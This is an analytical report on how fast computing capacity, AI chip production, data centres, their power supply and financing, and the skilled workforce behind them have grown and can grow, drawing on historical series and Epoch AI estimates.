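Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, growth is superexponential, and a forecast that assumes a constant rate will be too low. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) tests for superexponential growth in six historical series, covering storage, data transmission and calculation speed, each with and without an adjustment for cost or size. Five of the series start in the nineteenth century. The paper uses only machines that set a new record, so that the analysis doesn't depend on complete data.

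They fitted the curve

y(t) = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ)

where y is performance, t is time, and α and β set the level and the pace. The exponent λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. When λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by about 0.69 × |λ| years every year. With λ at −0.05, for instance, it would shrink by roughly four months per decade. In all six series λ was negative by a statistically significant amount, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the simple exponential.

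A shrinking doubling time eventually reaches zero, a singularity like the one in Davidson and colleagues' simulation, so any such trend has to break at some point. But a curve made of two exponentials, with a single change of growth rate between them much like Nordhaus's break in the 1940s, fits the data about equally well. It scored slightly better on five of the six series, but by too little to settle the matter. The choice of curve matters far more for a forecast than for describing the past, because the first curve keeps accelerating while the two-part curve continues at a steady rate.

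Progress since then is evidence against continued acceleration. Doubling times for CPUs got longer after 2005, and GPUs have not returned to the pace of 1985–2006. The LessWrong post *super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* argues that the long trend continued from 1900 to 2023, based on an old chart with one recent graphics card added. But a slow decade can be hard to see on a chart that covers more than a century and many powers of ten. If computing per dollar grew by 21% a year instead of 57% for ten years, computing would be about 14 times more expensive than expected, which is only about one power of ten on the chart.

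Computing power per dollar seems to have grown by roughly 50% a year on average since 1945, with long periods of much faster and much slower growth, rather than accelerating steadily. The average depends somewhat on the measure. *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), a comparison by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, found that the instructions per second a dollar buys had grown tenfold about every five years since the 1940s, or 58% a year. For floating-point operations, the kind used in scientific computing and AI, the best long series showed tenfold growth every 7.7 years, or 35% a year.

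### The world's total capacity

Nordhaus also estimated US computing power per hour worked, in units equal to the power of one person calculating by hand. It rose from about one unit in the middle of the twentieth century to about a trillion by 2005, or roughly 65% a year. This is not much faster than the 57% annual improvement in price-performance, so most of the growth came from cheaper computing rather than higher spending.

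*How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity* (Hilbert and López, 2012) gives the most thorough count of the whole world's computing capacity. It draws on more than 1,100 sources to estimate how much information people could store, communicate and compute between 1986 and 2007, using 60 technologies from books and vinyl records to mobile phones. Over that period, computing capacity rose from 730 trillion instructions per second to 196 billion billion, or about 81% a year.

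The computing capacity of general-purpose machines, such as personal computers, servers, games consoles and phones, grew more slowly than the total. Hilbert and López first put its growth at 58% a year and later revised it to 61%. The capacity of specialised chips grew by 86% a year in the revised figures. These chips include the microcontrollers in cars and microwave ovens, the signal processors in modems, and graphics chips. General-purpose machines' share of all capacity fell from 41% in 1986 to 3% in 2007. Growth in total capacity rose from about 63% a year in 1986–1993 to 95% a year in 2000–2007, as graphics chips came to make up most of it.

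Much of this capacity was not available for other work. A microcontroller built into an oven, for example, can't run payroll software. The inventory also counts what machines could do at full speed, although people were using perhaps 6 to 9% of their personal computers' capacity. It includes only three types of specialised chip, so the true total for those chips was higher.

Dividing this growth by Nordhaus's growth in price-performance also doesn't give the growth in spending. General-purpose capacity grew 61% a year, while Nordhaus estimates that computing per dollar grew by 84% or more a year for most of the same period. Together, those figures would mean that spending on computers fell by more than a tenth every year. More likely, the two series measure different things. Nordhaus tracks the benchmark scores of selected new machines, while Hilbert and López count basic instructions on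 everything in use, including pocket calculators.

Growth after 2007 is much less clear. AI Impacts (2016) estimated that the world's capacity at the end of 2015 was between 2 × 10^20 and 1.5 × 10^21 operations per second, which implies growth of only 0 to 25% a year since the 2007 inventory. AI Impacts called such a sharp slowdown surprising.

The estimate is very uncertain because it is based on spending rather than a count of machines. AI Impacts divided global hardware spending in 2015, which different sources put at between $300 billion and $1,500 billion, by the price of the cheapest hardware available, about $3 for a billion operations per second. It then multiplied the result by three, assuming that machines last three years. Because people had probably bought less hardware in earlier years, and not always the cheapest, AI Impacts divided the bottom of the range by four. That put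 it below the 2007 figure, so AI Impacts raised it to match. The lower growth rate of 0% therefore reflects an assumption that capacity didn't shrink. The upper growth rate is also sensitive to the 2007 inventory, and would be 41% instead of 25% if that inventory was three times too high. AI Impacts now labels the page out of date.

Still, the spending method is a useful check on extrapolation. In research notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Vipul Naik extrapolated the earlier growth to 2014 and guessed that the world's computers could do 10^22 to 10^24 operations per second. AI Impacts pointed out that this much hardware would have cost at least 13% of gross world product each year. Later inventories are hard to use in place of these estimates. For example, CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*, from a Chinese state think tank, counts only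 servers in its general-purpose figures, omitting personal computers and phones.

### Steady growth and sudden demand

The long historical series are good evidence that computing power can grow by around half every year for decades, even as the underlying technology is completely replaced several times. Few other products have come close to this rate. In the half-century after its introduction, electricity became about 6% cheaper each year relative to wages, while computing after 1945 became about 37% cheaper each year.

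Past growth in computing power is weak evidence about how supply would respond if demand suddenly jumped. Sales records show how many computers people bought, but not how many more the factories could have made. Price-performance trends are even weaker evidence, because price-performance can improve for years without anyone building a new factory. Naik's notes, which nobody has independently vetted, report that the chip industry could catch up within six months when new orders ran 40% ahead of deliveries. A rush to automate the economy could increase orders many times over, and the factories to fill them might not exist.

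A surge in demand can also make price-performance worse, since sellers can charge more for the same chip. Nvidia earns high margins on its AI chips. Google has mostly used its own chips, which it gets at close to production cost. It got about 3.6 trillion bit-operations per second per dollar from its TPU v6e, compared with 1.4 trillion for the average AI chip sold in late 2025. Part of that gap is profit, though designs and workloads also differ.

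Even a very long trend can end quickly. By 2005, CPUs had improved rapidly for 60 years, but within about a decade the gains had dropped to a few percent a year.

### How much further each chip can improve

Several of the methods that chipmakers have used to improve each chip are running into limits:

- **Transistors.** *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely (2023)* finds that the cost of each logic gate has improved more slowly than Moore's law since the 28-nanometre generation of the early 2010s, and density since the 14-nanometre generation a few years later.
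- **Size.** Chip factories print circuits through a mask that can cover only a limited area at a time. Nvidia's largest chips had come close to that limit by 2024, when the company began joining two pieces of silicon to make one GPU.
- **Power.** The company's top data centre chip drew 171 watts in 2007 and 1,100 watts in 2025, and all of that power turns into heat.
- **Precision.** Calculating with shorter numbers is faster. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) credits specialisation, including shorter number formats, with up to a tenfold gain in price-performance. But chips have already gone from 32 bits to 16, 8 and even 4, so few halvings remain.
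- **Memory.** Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit computing speed grew 62% a year, but the rate at which chips can fetch data from memory grew only 23%. Chips that wait for data can't reach their rated speed.

Costs have also been rising. Launch prices of Nvidia's data centre chips rose about 15% a year, so a 62% annual gain in speed was only a 41% gain in speed per dollar. Nagy and colleagues cite a 2004 observation by the investor Steve Jurvetson that the cost of a chip factory was doubling every three years. Chipmakers can afford that only if their sales keep growing.

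Computing price-performance is still far below its physical limit. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of automation, estimates this limit from the energy that computing needs, assuming about 5 × 10^15 operations per joule, electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour, and hardware costs spread over ten years. This gives a maximum of about 10^23 operations a year per dollar of hardware, compared with about 10^18 today. Closing this 100,000-fold gap would take about 29 years if price-performance improved by 49% a year, or 43 years at 31%. The estimate is uncertain, and other bottlenecks might stop progress earlier. Once price-performance stops improving, total computing capacity can grow only as fast as people can build more chips and the power plants to run them.

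## Chip sales and data centre records: how fast AI hardware is growing now

AI chip makers report their revenue but seldom how many chips they ship, so Epoch AI estimates shipments from revenue. For Nvidia, it takes data centre revenue, excluding networking equipment, assumes that 95 to 99% of it comes from hardware, and uses price estimates and executives' remarks to divide it among chip models. That data centre revenue rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $102.3 billion two years later.

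Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent $23.3 billion on Nvidia's B300 in the third quarter of 2025. At about $43,000 each, that is 541,000 chips, with a 90% range of 461,000 to 638,000. Each B300 does about two and a half times the work of an H100, so together they count as 1.37 million H100-equivalents.

Estimates for other companies are rougher. Google keeps most of its own AI chips, called TPUs, so Epoch AI infers their number from the revenue of Broadcom, which helps design and supply them. The 90% range for the newest TPU in October 2025 was 14,000 to 45,000. Epoch AI has no revenue model for the Chinese company Huawei, and it says of those ranges in its notes, "Don't take them too literally."

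Growth rates are more reliable than the totals, because a constant percentage error cancels out. If Epoch AI estimated every chip price 10% too high, it would undercount chips in every quarter but find the same growth rate.

### From 6× to 2.5× a year

In January 2026, Epoch AI published its growth figure of 3.3× a year since 2022. In October, Josh You reported growth of 2.5× a year since 2024 in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Both figures describe growth in newly added computing capacity rather than in the total stock.

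The January and October growth rates differ largely because only the January trend includes the surge of 2023. Additions grew roughly 6× that year, according to Epoch AI, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The January figure may also be too high because Epoch AI's records for AMD, Amazon and Huawei begin only in 2024. Epoch AI expects the effect to be small, since it estimates that these companies made up less than 10% of production at the time. But in its own table they account for about a quarter of the compute sold in the first quarter of 2024, although the Amazon numbers are speculative. If their share had been similar before then, adding them partway through would make true growth of about 3× a year look like 3.3×.

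The slowdown since 2023 is too large for these gaps to explain. Growth may have continued to slow since 2024, but that is much less certain. Epoch AI finds some evidence of it, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between products. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation of chips, Rubin, but had recorded no revenue from them by the end of its July quarter.

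When growth in annual additions slows, growth in the total stock slows with a delay. If the stock tripled in 2025 to reach 20 million H100-equivalents, about 13 million of those were new. If additions then grew 2.5× a year, they would reach 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027. The stock would grow 2.7× in 2026 and 2.6× in 2027, getting closer to 2.5× each year.

Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as outstripping supply in November 2026, so weak demand doesn't explain the slowdown. Growth of 2.5× a year is therefore probably close to the most the industry could deliver with the factories it had, but it might deliver more after a few years of heavier investment.

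### More chips and faster chips

Compute sold can grow because factories make more chips or because each chip does more work. Only the first requires more manufacturing capacity. If factories made the same number of chips every year but each year's chips were 1.6 times as fast as the last year's, compute sold would grow by 60% a year without any new production lines. Larger orders don't make faster designs arrive sooner, so in a sudden rush to automate, most of the extra supply would have to come from making more chips.

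The 2025 study of leading AI supercomputers found that the two contributed equally, but its dataset covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of AI supercomputer capacity. Sales figures show how much the split can change. The Nvidia and Google rows below are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, and the Broadcom row is from Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*.

| Hardware | Period | Growth in compute | Growth in number of chips | Growth in compute per chip |
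|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025, per year | 2.5× | 1.6× | 1.6× |
| Nvidia and Google chips | Early 2023 to early 2024 | 5.9× | 3.7× | 1.6× |
| Nvidia chips, except the H20 | Mid-2024 to autumn 2025 | 3.2× | 1.3× | 2.4× |
| TPUs shipped by Broadcom | Second to third quarter of 2026 | 2.0× | 1.65× | 1.2× |

(The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China and had almost stopped selling by late 2025.)

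Most of the 2023 surge came from making more chips. In the following period, Nvidia sold only about a third more chips but three times as much compute, so its manufacturing seems to have barely grown.

Most of the growth did come from manufacturing when it is measured in pieces of silicon rather than in chips. An H100 contains one large piece of processor silicon, while Blackwell chips such as the B300 contain two of roughly the same size. By autumn 2025, more than 90% of the Nvidia chips in the estimate were Blackwells. Nvidia was therefore using about 2.5 times as many pieces of silicon as a year earlier, and each piece did only about a quarter more work.

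Broadcom's jump also came mainly from volume. Shipments rose by about 65% in one quarter, to roughly 800,000 chips. Four quarters of growth at that rate would multiply quarterly shipments more than sevenfold. However, a single quarter is weak evidence of a trend, and one company can grow faster than its industry for a while.

### From silicon to a working server

Making more chips means expanding several industries at once, and some of them can expand much faster than others.

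The supply chain starts with lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on discs of silicon called wafers. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes all the commercial machines that use it. ASML depends on specialised suppliers of lasers, mirrors and other parts, so it can't raise output quickly by hiring more people to assemble machines.

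Chip plants take longer to build than almost anything else in the AI hardware supply chain. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, started building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production in late 2024. Experienced builders in Taiwan can work faster, but most of the chips sold over the next two years will come from plants that already exist or are well under construction.

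Even so, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that memory and packaging, rather than processor silicon, limited the output of AI chips in 2025. Silicon probably wasn't the limit because TSMC's advanced plants also make processors for phones and personal computers, so TSMC could give AI companies a larger share of its existing capacity. Once AI chips take up most of that advanced capacity, making more of them will require more plants.

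High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips placed right next to the processor. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. AI developers need more of it with each generation of processors. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a rack of 72 GB200 processors holds 13.4 terabytes, while the same rack with the newer GB300 holds 20.7, so memory makers would have to supply 54% more to equip the same number of racks. The total speed at which the world's AI chips can read their memory is growing 4.1× a year, compared with 3.4× for computing power.

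Packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks on a densely wired base. It needs its own production lines, so a company with plenty of finished silicon may still be unable to complete its chips. Larger chips make the shortage worse, because a package with two processors and more memory stacks uses more packaging capacity than an H100 did, even though it counts as one chip.

The next step is installing the servers, racks and cables. Nvidia had sold about 48,000 of its 72-processor racks by the end of 2025. Companies have shortened installation more than any other step. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install new hardware and start earning money from it. By late 2025 it was doing this "within weeks", according to Epoch AI.

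These delays partly overlap, because a company can order memory and servers while a chip plant is still under construction. But each supplier must decide whether to expand years before it knows how much the others will produce. A memory company that builds for a tripling of demand will lose a lot of money if packaging capacity only doubles. Suppliers therefore have reason to be cautious, and the next shortage may be at a different step from the last one.

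### Data centres and their power

Chips also need a building with enough electricity and cooling. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and permits to track 86 sites, which hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. The largest have gone from empty land to operation in under two years.

Owners start running chips before a whole site is ready. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025, 250,000 in December and 510,000 in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, had no operating compute in February 2025, 280,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 and 560,000 in April 2026. Some sites are slower. The records for Google's site in Fort Wayne begin in September 2024, and Epoch AI expected the first chips there to start running only in December 2026.

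The largest site had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026, doubling roughly every seven months. If that continued, the largest site would have around 5 million by January 2028. The largest then planned for that date, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, would have 3.7 million. But this shortfall is weak evidence of a slowdown, since a company that can build a data centre in under two years doesn't need to reveal its plans much further ahead than that.

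The record for power capacity at a single site has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months since mid-2024. Compute at the record sites has grown 3.3× a year and power 2.3×, so compute per watt has risen by about 40% a year.

Compute can grow faster than electricity use because newer chips do more work per watt. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Nvidia's B200 draws 1,200 watts but does about two and a half times as much work as an H100, or nearly 50% more per watt. Google's TPUv7 does about 70% more per watt than an H100. The owner of an older data centre can add compute by replacing its chips, without a larger power connection. But not every new chip brings these gains. The B300 draws 1,400 watts and is no faster than the B200 at 8-bit calculations, although it has more memory.

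The chips account for only part of a site's electricity. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity in mid-2026. That is nearly 1.6 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, more than twice what an H100 itself draws. The rest powers other server parts, networking and cooling, or is spare capacity. Worldwide, the AI chips sold by the start of 2026 would by themselves draw more than 10 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

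Better efficiency slows the growth in power demand but doesn't stop it. If compute grows 2.5× a year and compute per watt grows 1.4×, power demand rises by nearly 80% a year. If AI used 30 gigawatts in 2026, at that rate it would need more than 500 gigawatts by 2031, a little more than the average electricity use of the United States.

Official forecasts are far lower. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) describes an International Energy Agency report, which finds that power production and distribution are barely keeping up with AI data centres. It counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. If power demand doubles over four years, it grows by only 19% a year. With compute per watt still improving by 40% a year, that growth in power would let the stock of compute grow about 1.7× a year, well below its current pace.

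The forecast may prove too low, but rapid growth at single sites doesn't show that the whole power system can keep up. A data centre can double its power use every ten months while it is a small customer on a large grid, but Binder calculates that total electricity generation would take about four years to double even in an all-out investment boom.

Getting electricity to a site involves several separate delays. The local grid operator has to study whether the network can carry the extra load and may have to build new lines or substations. The developer also needs large transformers and switchgear, which manufacturers mostly build to order, and the electricians who install them are also scarce. Some developers install gas turbines on site to avoid waiting for the grid, but then they compete with power companies for turbines.

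Developers have therefore looked for places that already have power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) follows five data centres that will serve Anthropic. The companies behind three of them, TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, began as bitcoin miners and had large power connections before they turned to AI. These connections help explain how new sites can open so quickly, but their supply is limited. Once developers have used them up, they will have to wait for new ones, and construction times from 2024 to 2026 may no longer be a good guide.

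Morales's article presents power grids, rather than chips, as the real bottleneck. Epoch AI has evidence that memory and packaging limited chip output in 2025. Both shortages can exist at once, since one company may have chips on order but no powered building to put them in, while another has the building and is waiting for chips. Chip rental prices rose in early 2026, which shows that working compute was scarce but not which shortage was responsible.

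### Paying for the build-out

Buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, more than half of it on Nvidia's GB300, according to Epoch AI. That figure excludes buildings, networking and power equipment. Epoch AI also reports that US investment in computing infrastructure rose to 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its share before the boom.

Until recently the largest buyers could pay for this out of their own earnings. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that these five companies' capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. They would then have to cover the difference by borrowing, issuing shares or using savings. They could do so for years if lenders expect AI to earn the money back, but hardware growth would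 then depend on lenders' confidence as well as on factories.

Epoch AI's August 2026 study of Anthropic examines how far that confidence goes. In November 2025, Anthropic had annualised revenue of less than $9 billion and announced a $50 billion plan for computing infrastructure in the United States. Epoch AI found nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan. Investors agreed to much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in the spring of 2026.

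About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company set up only for this deal borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments go towards repaying the lenders, who can claim the equipment if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, so they never have much more at risk than the hardware delivered.

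Broadcom, which profits from selling the chips, has promised to cover up to a reported $29 billion of losses on $30 billion of the debt. The largest part of that debt pays 5.75% interest. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without Broadcom's guarantee, at 8.5%. The guarantee is worth at most the difference of 2.75 percentage points to investors, because the unprotected lenders are also repaid last, and part of their higher rate compensates for that.

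Another $15.2 billion pays for the five data centres, which will provide 1.43 gigawatts for computing equipment. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack, which rents the buildings and leases them on to Anthropic, stops paying. Loans for the Lake Mariner site in New York State still carry 7.75% interest, which Epoch AI attributes partly to the risk of construction delays. Debt for the chips and buildings together comes to roughly $45 billion per gigawatt, close to the $50 billion that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given as a possible total cost.

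Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. But The Information describes capital as the primary bottleneck, in an article about a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, three companies that rent out AI chips. Both may be right about different borrowers. Anthropic could borrow cheaply because Google and Broadcom backed it, while a smaller company without such partners would have to pay more or build less.

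Anthropic is also a favourable test case because its annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026. Its lenders might be less willing to lend to an AI company whose sales had stalled. The guarantees are also hard to repeat at a larger scale. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of equipment by the end of 2028. At the price of the first deal, that would cost up to about $700 billion, and Broadcom could hardly guarantee most of it. If demand for AI fell, the borrowers would struggle to pay just as the used chips backing the loans lost value.

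For now, the leading AI companies are rapidly increasing their spending. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its spending is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

The world as a whole can't keep increasing its spending that fast. If performance per dollar improves by 30 to 50% a year, spending would have to roughly triple each year for total AI compute to grow 4× a year. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach between $7 trillion and $9.5 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to dramatically speed up the whole economy.

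If annual spending instead levelled off at $1 trillion, factories would keep adding chips to the stock, and each year's purchases would provide 30 to 50% more compute than the last. Nearly all of that increase would have to come from better or cheaper chips.

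## Employment data: how fast skilled labour can be hired and trained

Building AI systems still takes people, from the electricians who wire data centres to the researchers who train models. Whole occupations usually grow by less than 5% a year, more slowly than the leading AI companies, whose staff numbers have grown almost as fast as the world's supply of compute.

### Staff numbers at AI companies

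Heninger (2025) estimated in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* that the number of employees was growing 2× a year at OpenAI, 2.4× at Anthropic and 1.4× at Google DeepMind. Most of the employee counts came from market research firms, which don't always explain their methods. Many counts also lacked an exact date, and the choice of date can change a growth rate by as much as 0.4× a year.

The estimate for Anthropic was close to the headcount it later reported. Heninger put its staff at about 2,300 in 2025, and growth of 2.4× would have brought that to about 5,500 a year later. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic reported about 5,300 employees as of 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

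Heninger's growth rate for OpenAI looks about right, but the 2025 headcount of 7,400 was far too high. In March 2026 the company had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, which meant hiring about 12 people a day, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. Counts from press reports, which Epoch AI uses, were about half as large as the market research figures and gave growth of 1.7× a year for OpenAI and 3× for Anthropic. Epoch AI warns that press figures may already be months old when they are reported.

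The table below uses the filing and press reports, including 2023 figures from Pasricha, in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*.

| Company | Period | Employees | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Start of 2023 to late 2023 | 85 to 300 | at least 3.5× |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 to September 2026 | 940 to 5,300 | 2.7× |
| OpenAI | February to November 2023 | 375 to 770 | 2.6× |
| OpenAI | November 2023 to March 2026 | 770 to 4,500 | 2.1× |
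| OpenAI (plan) | March to December 2026 | 4,500 to 8,000 | 2.1× |

Growth has slowed at both companies as they have got bigger, though it is still close to the 2.5× a year at which sales of AI compute are growing. Research staff have probably grown more slowly than the totals. Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. (Job postings show whom a company wants to hire, which may differ from whom it employs.)

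These companies can grow so fast because they are small compared with the pool they hire from. Heninger puts employment in the US technology industry at about 6.4 million. OpenAI's planned 8,000 employees and Anthropic's 5,300 are together about 0.2% of that, so the two companies could double by attracting another 0.2%. If they doubled every year, they would need the whole industry's workforce in about nine years. Heninger extrapolated the trends to 2047 and got 600 billion employees for Anthropic alone, many times the world's population.

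AI companies mostly hire people who already have the skills, from other employers. Attracting them is expensive. Anthropic's staff cost it more than $100,000 per person per month, according to Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. Much of this is paid in shares. EconoTimes reports that personnel costs in the first half of 2026 were $3.15 billion, almost six times those of a year earlier, and that stock-based pay accounted for $1.9 billion of the increase. If headcount grew about 2.7× over the same period, the cost of each employee roughly doubled. Part of that rise may reflect the higher value of Anthropic's shares, but few other employers could match the pay.

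### Growth of whole occupations

An occupation grows only when more people enter it than leave, so employers can't expand it by hiring each other's workers. Many entrants have to train first.

The US Labor Department expects the number of electricians to grow by 9.5% from 2024 to 2034, which is less than 1% a year but three times as fast as employment overall (quoted in Ma 2026, *The U.S. construction industry's need for labor is soaring*). Data centre employment was expected to grow much faster, rising 30% from 2023 to reach 650,000 in 2026 (Kalser 2026, *Data center employers face acute shortage of skilled workers, report finds*).

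UNESCO counted 13.7% more researchers worldwide in 2018 than in 2014. Official statistics don't list semiconductor engineers as a separate occupation. The closest substitute is a 2023 forecast for the whole US chip workforce, from technicians to engineers. The US Semiconductor Industry Association and the consultancy Oxford Economics projected that it would grow from about 345,000 to 460,000 by 2030.

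| Group | Period | Total growth | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US jobs | 2024–2034 (forecast) | 3.1% | 0.3% | 227 years |
| US skilled trades | 2024–2034 (forecast) | 5.3% | 0.5% | 134 years |
| US heating and cooling technicians | 2024–2034 (forecast) | 8.1% | 0.8% | 89 years |
| US electricians | 2024–2034 (forecast) | 9.5% | 0.9% | 76 years |
| Researchers worldwide | 2014–2018 | 13.7% | 3.3% | 22 years |
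| US chip industry workers | 2023–2030 (forecast) | 33% | 4.2% | 17 years |
| Data centre workers | 2023–2026 (partly forecast) | 30% | 9.1% | 8 years |

The association expected 67,000 of the 115,000 new chip jobs in its forecast to stay unfilled if Americans kept completing the relevant degrees and courses at the current rate. In that case, the chip workforce would grow by only about 2% a year.

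None of these figures is an upper limit on how fast the skilled workforce can grow. The Labor Department assumes in its forecasts that the economy will develop much as it has before, so the forecasts are little help in estimating how many people would train as electricians if the pay tripled. Knowing how long training takes helps with that estimate.

### How long training takes

An American electrician usually trains as an apprentice for four or five years. An engineer needs a four-year degree, and a researcher typically spends another five or six years on a doctorate. Technicians who run the machines in chip plants often have a two-year qualification, and some start after a course lasting a few weeks.

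If demand for electricians jumped at the start of 2027 and more people immediately began apprenticeships, the first of them would qualify in 2031. Over those four years, sales of AI compute would grow 39-fold if they kept growing at their current rate. Extra engineers would also be available in 2031 at the earliest, and extra researchers with doctorates in about 2036.

Some help would come sooner, because apprentices do useful work under supervision from their first months and people who are nearly trained can change direction. A physics student in the last year of a doctorate can take a job in AI, and an electrical engineering graduate can work on chips instead of cars, though another field then loses that person.

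A large increase in training also takes a long time to change the size of an occupation. The United States has about 820,000 electricians. Suppose 80,000 people qualify each year and 72,000 leave, which roughly matches the growth the Labor Department forecasts. If the number of apprentices starting each year doubled today, the occupation would keep growing by 8,000 a year for four years and then by 88,000 a year. After ten years there would be about 1.4 million electricians, 1.7 times as many as now, an average growth rate of about 5% a year.

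Doubling the intake once is well short of the most a country could do. The limit might be the number of people who can teach. If each qualified worker trains *a* apprentices and the training takes *T* years, the number of qualified workers can grow each year by a factor of

(1 + a)^(1/T)

If each qualified worker trains one apprentice at a time and training takes four years, the workforce can grow by 19% a year before retirements. With three apprentices each, it can grow by 41%, though qualified workers would have less time for their own work. Shortening the training has a larger effect. If it took six months, the workforce could quadruple every year even with one apprentice each.

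### The construction squeeze of 2026

The AI build-out is already testing how quickly the skilled construction workforce can grow. In January 2026 the Associated Builders and Contractors (ABC), a US trade association, estimated that the construction industry would need 349,000 new workers that year and 456,000 in 2027. *Construction Industry Must Attract 349,000 Workers in 2026 Despite Macroeconomic Headwinds* (Construction Executive, 2026) explains ABC's method.

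ABC starts from forecasts of construction spending. In past data, each additional $1 billion of inflation-adjusted spending was associated with about 3,450 more construction jobs, or about one job per $290,000. ABC applies that ratio to the forecast increase and also allows for job openings, unemployed construction workers and expected retirements.

Retirements account for more than half of the 349,000 workers in ABC's 2026 figure, so growth in construction accounts for fewer than 175,000, or about 2% of the industry's workforce of roughly 8 million. The figure was also lower than in recent years because forecasters expected hardly any growth in total construction spending, despite the boom in data centres.

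The estimate may already have been too low within days of its release. Ma reports that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle then forecast combined capital spending of about $700 billion in 2026, up from $400 billion in 2025. ABC's ratio applies to only part of this increase, because much of the money buys chips and some of it goes abroad. If a quarter of the increase paid for construction in the United States, the ratio would give about 260,000 more jobs.

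ABC's model can give a rough idea of how many recruits the industry needs if it keeps building as it has. Its ratio is an average across all kinds of construction, so it can't show how many electricians a data centre needs or whether a shortage of them will delay it. The model also leaves out much of what happens in a shortage, such as wages rising, some people returning to the trade and some customers postponing projects. ABC also has an interest in the result, since its members want more workers, and its chief executive used the announcement to call for a new visa system. The model is proprietary, so outsiders can't check it.

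Other evidence points to a shortage, especially of electricians. In a 2025 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, another trade group, 92% of the construction firms that were hiring had trouble finding qualified workers. Even so, specialised trade firms working on non-residential buildings added 95,000 jobs between August 2024 and January 2026.

Some of those workers came from other building work. Scotty Wristen, a master electrician in Abilene, Texas, the site of the Stargate data centre, told CNBC that data centre jobs paid at least three times what he could offer, and that one local company had lost 42 workers in a single day (cited in Voltgrid News, *Data Center Labor Shortage*, 2026). The pay comparison is one man's account, and CNBC had no figure for how many workers had left homebuilding. But ABC's chief economist, Anirban Basu, has also said that data centres are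 worsening labour shortages in the construction of apartments, factories and healthcare buildings. *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026) also reports higher wages in the trades and higher costs for homes and businesses.

A single data centre can therefore be built in under two years without the country having many more electricians, but it is much harder for every site to do this at once. Kalser reports that the staffing company Kelly Services suggests data centres recruit from telecommunications and power grid companies. That would help fill jobs at the data centres, but it would take workers from the grid companies that the data centres are waiting on for connections.

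### The Second World War as a test of maximum effort

For a sense of how fast skilled work can expand when a country gives it priority over almost everything else, the best-documented case is American war production. President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft a year in May 1940, when the country's factories were making a few thousand. The table gives output and employment in round numbers. (A ship's deadweight tonnage is the weight it can carry.)

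| Year | Military aircraft built | Total airframe weight (million pounds) | Jobs in the aircraft industry | Merchant ships built (million deadweight tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 19,000 | 80 | 350,000 | 1 |
| 1942 | 48,000 | 275 | 830,000 | 8 |
| 1943 | 86,000 | 650 | 1,350,000 | 19 |
| 1944 | 96,000 | 950 | 1,300,000 | 16 |

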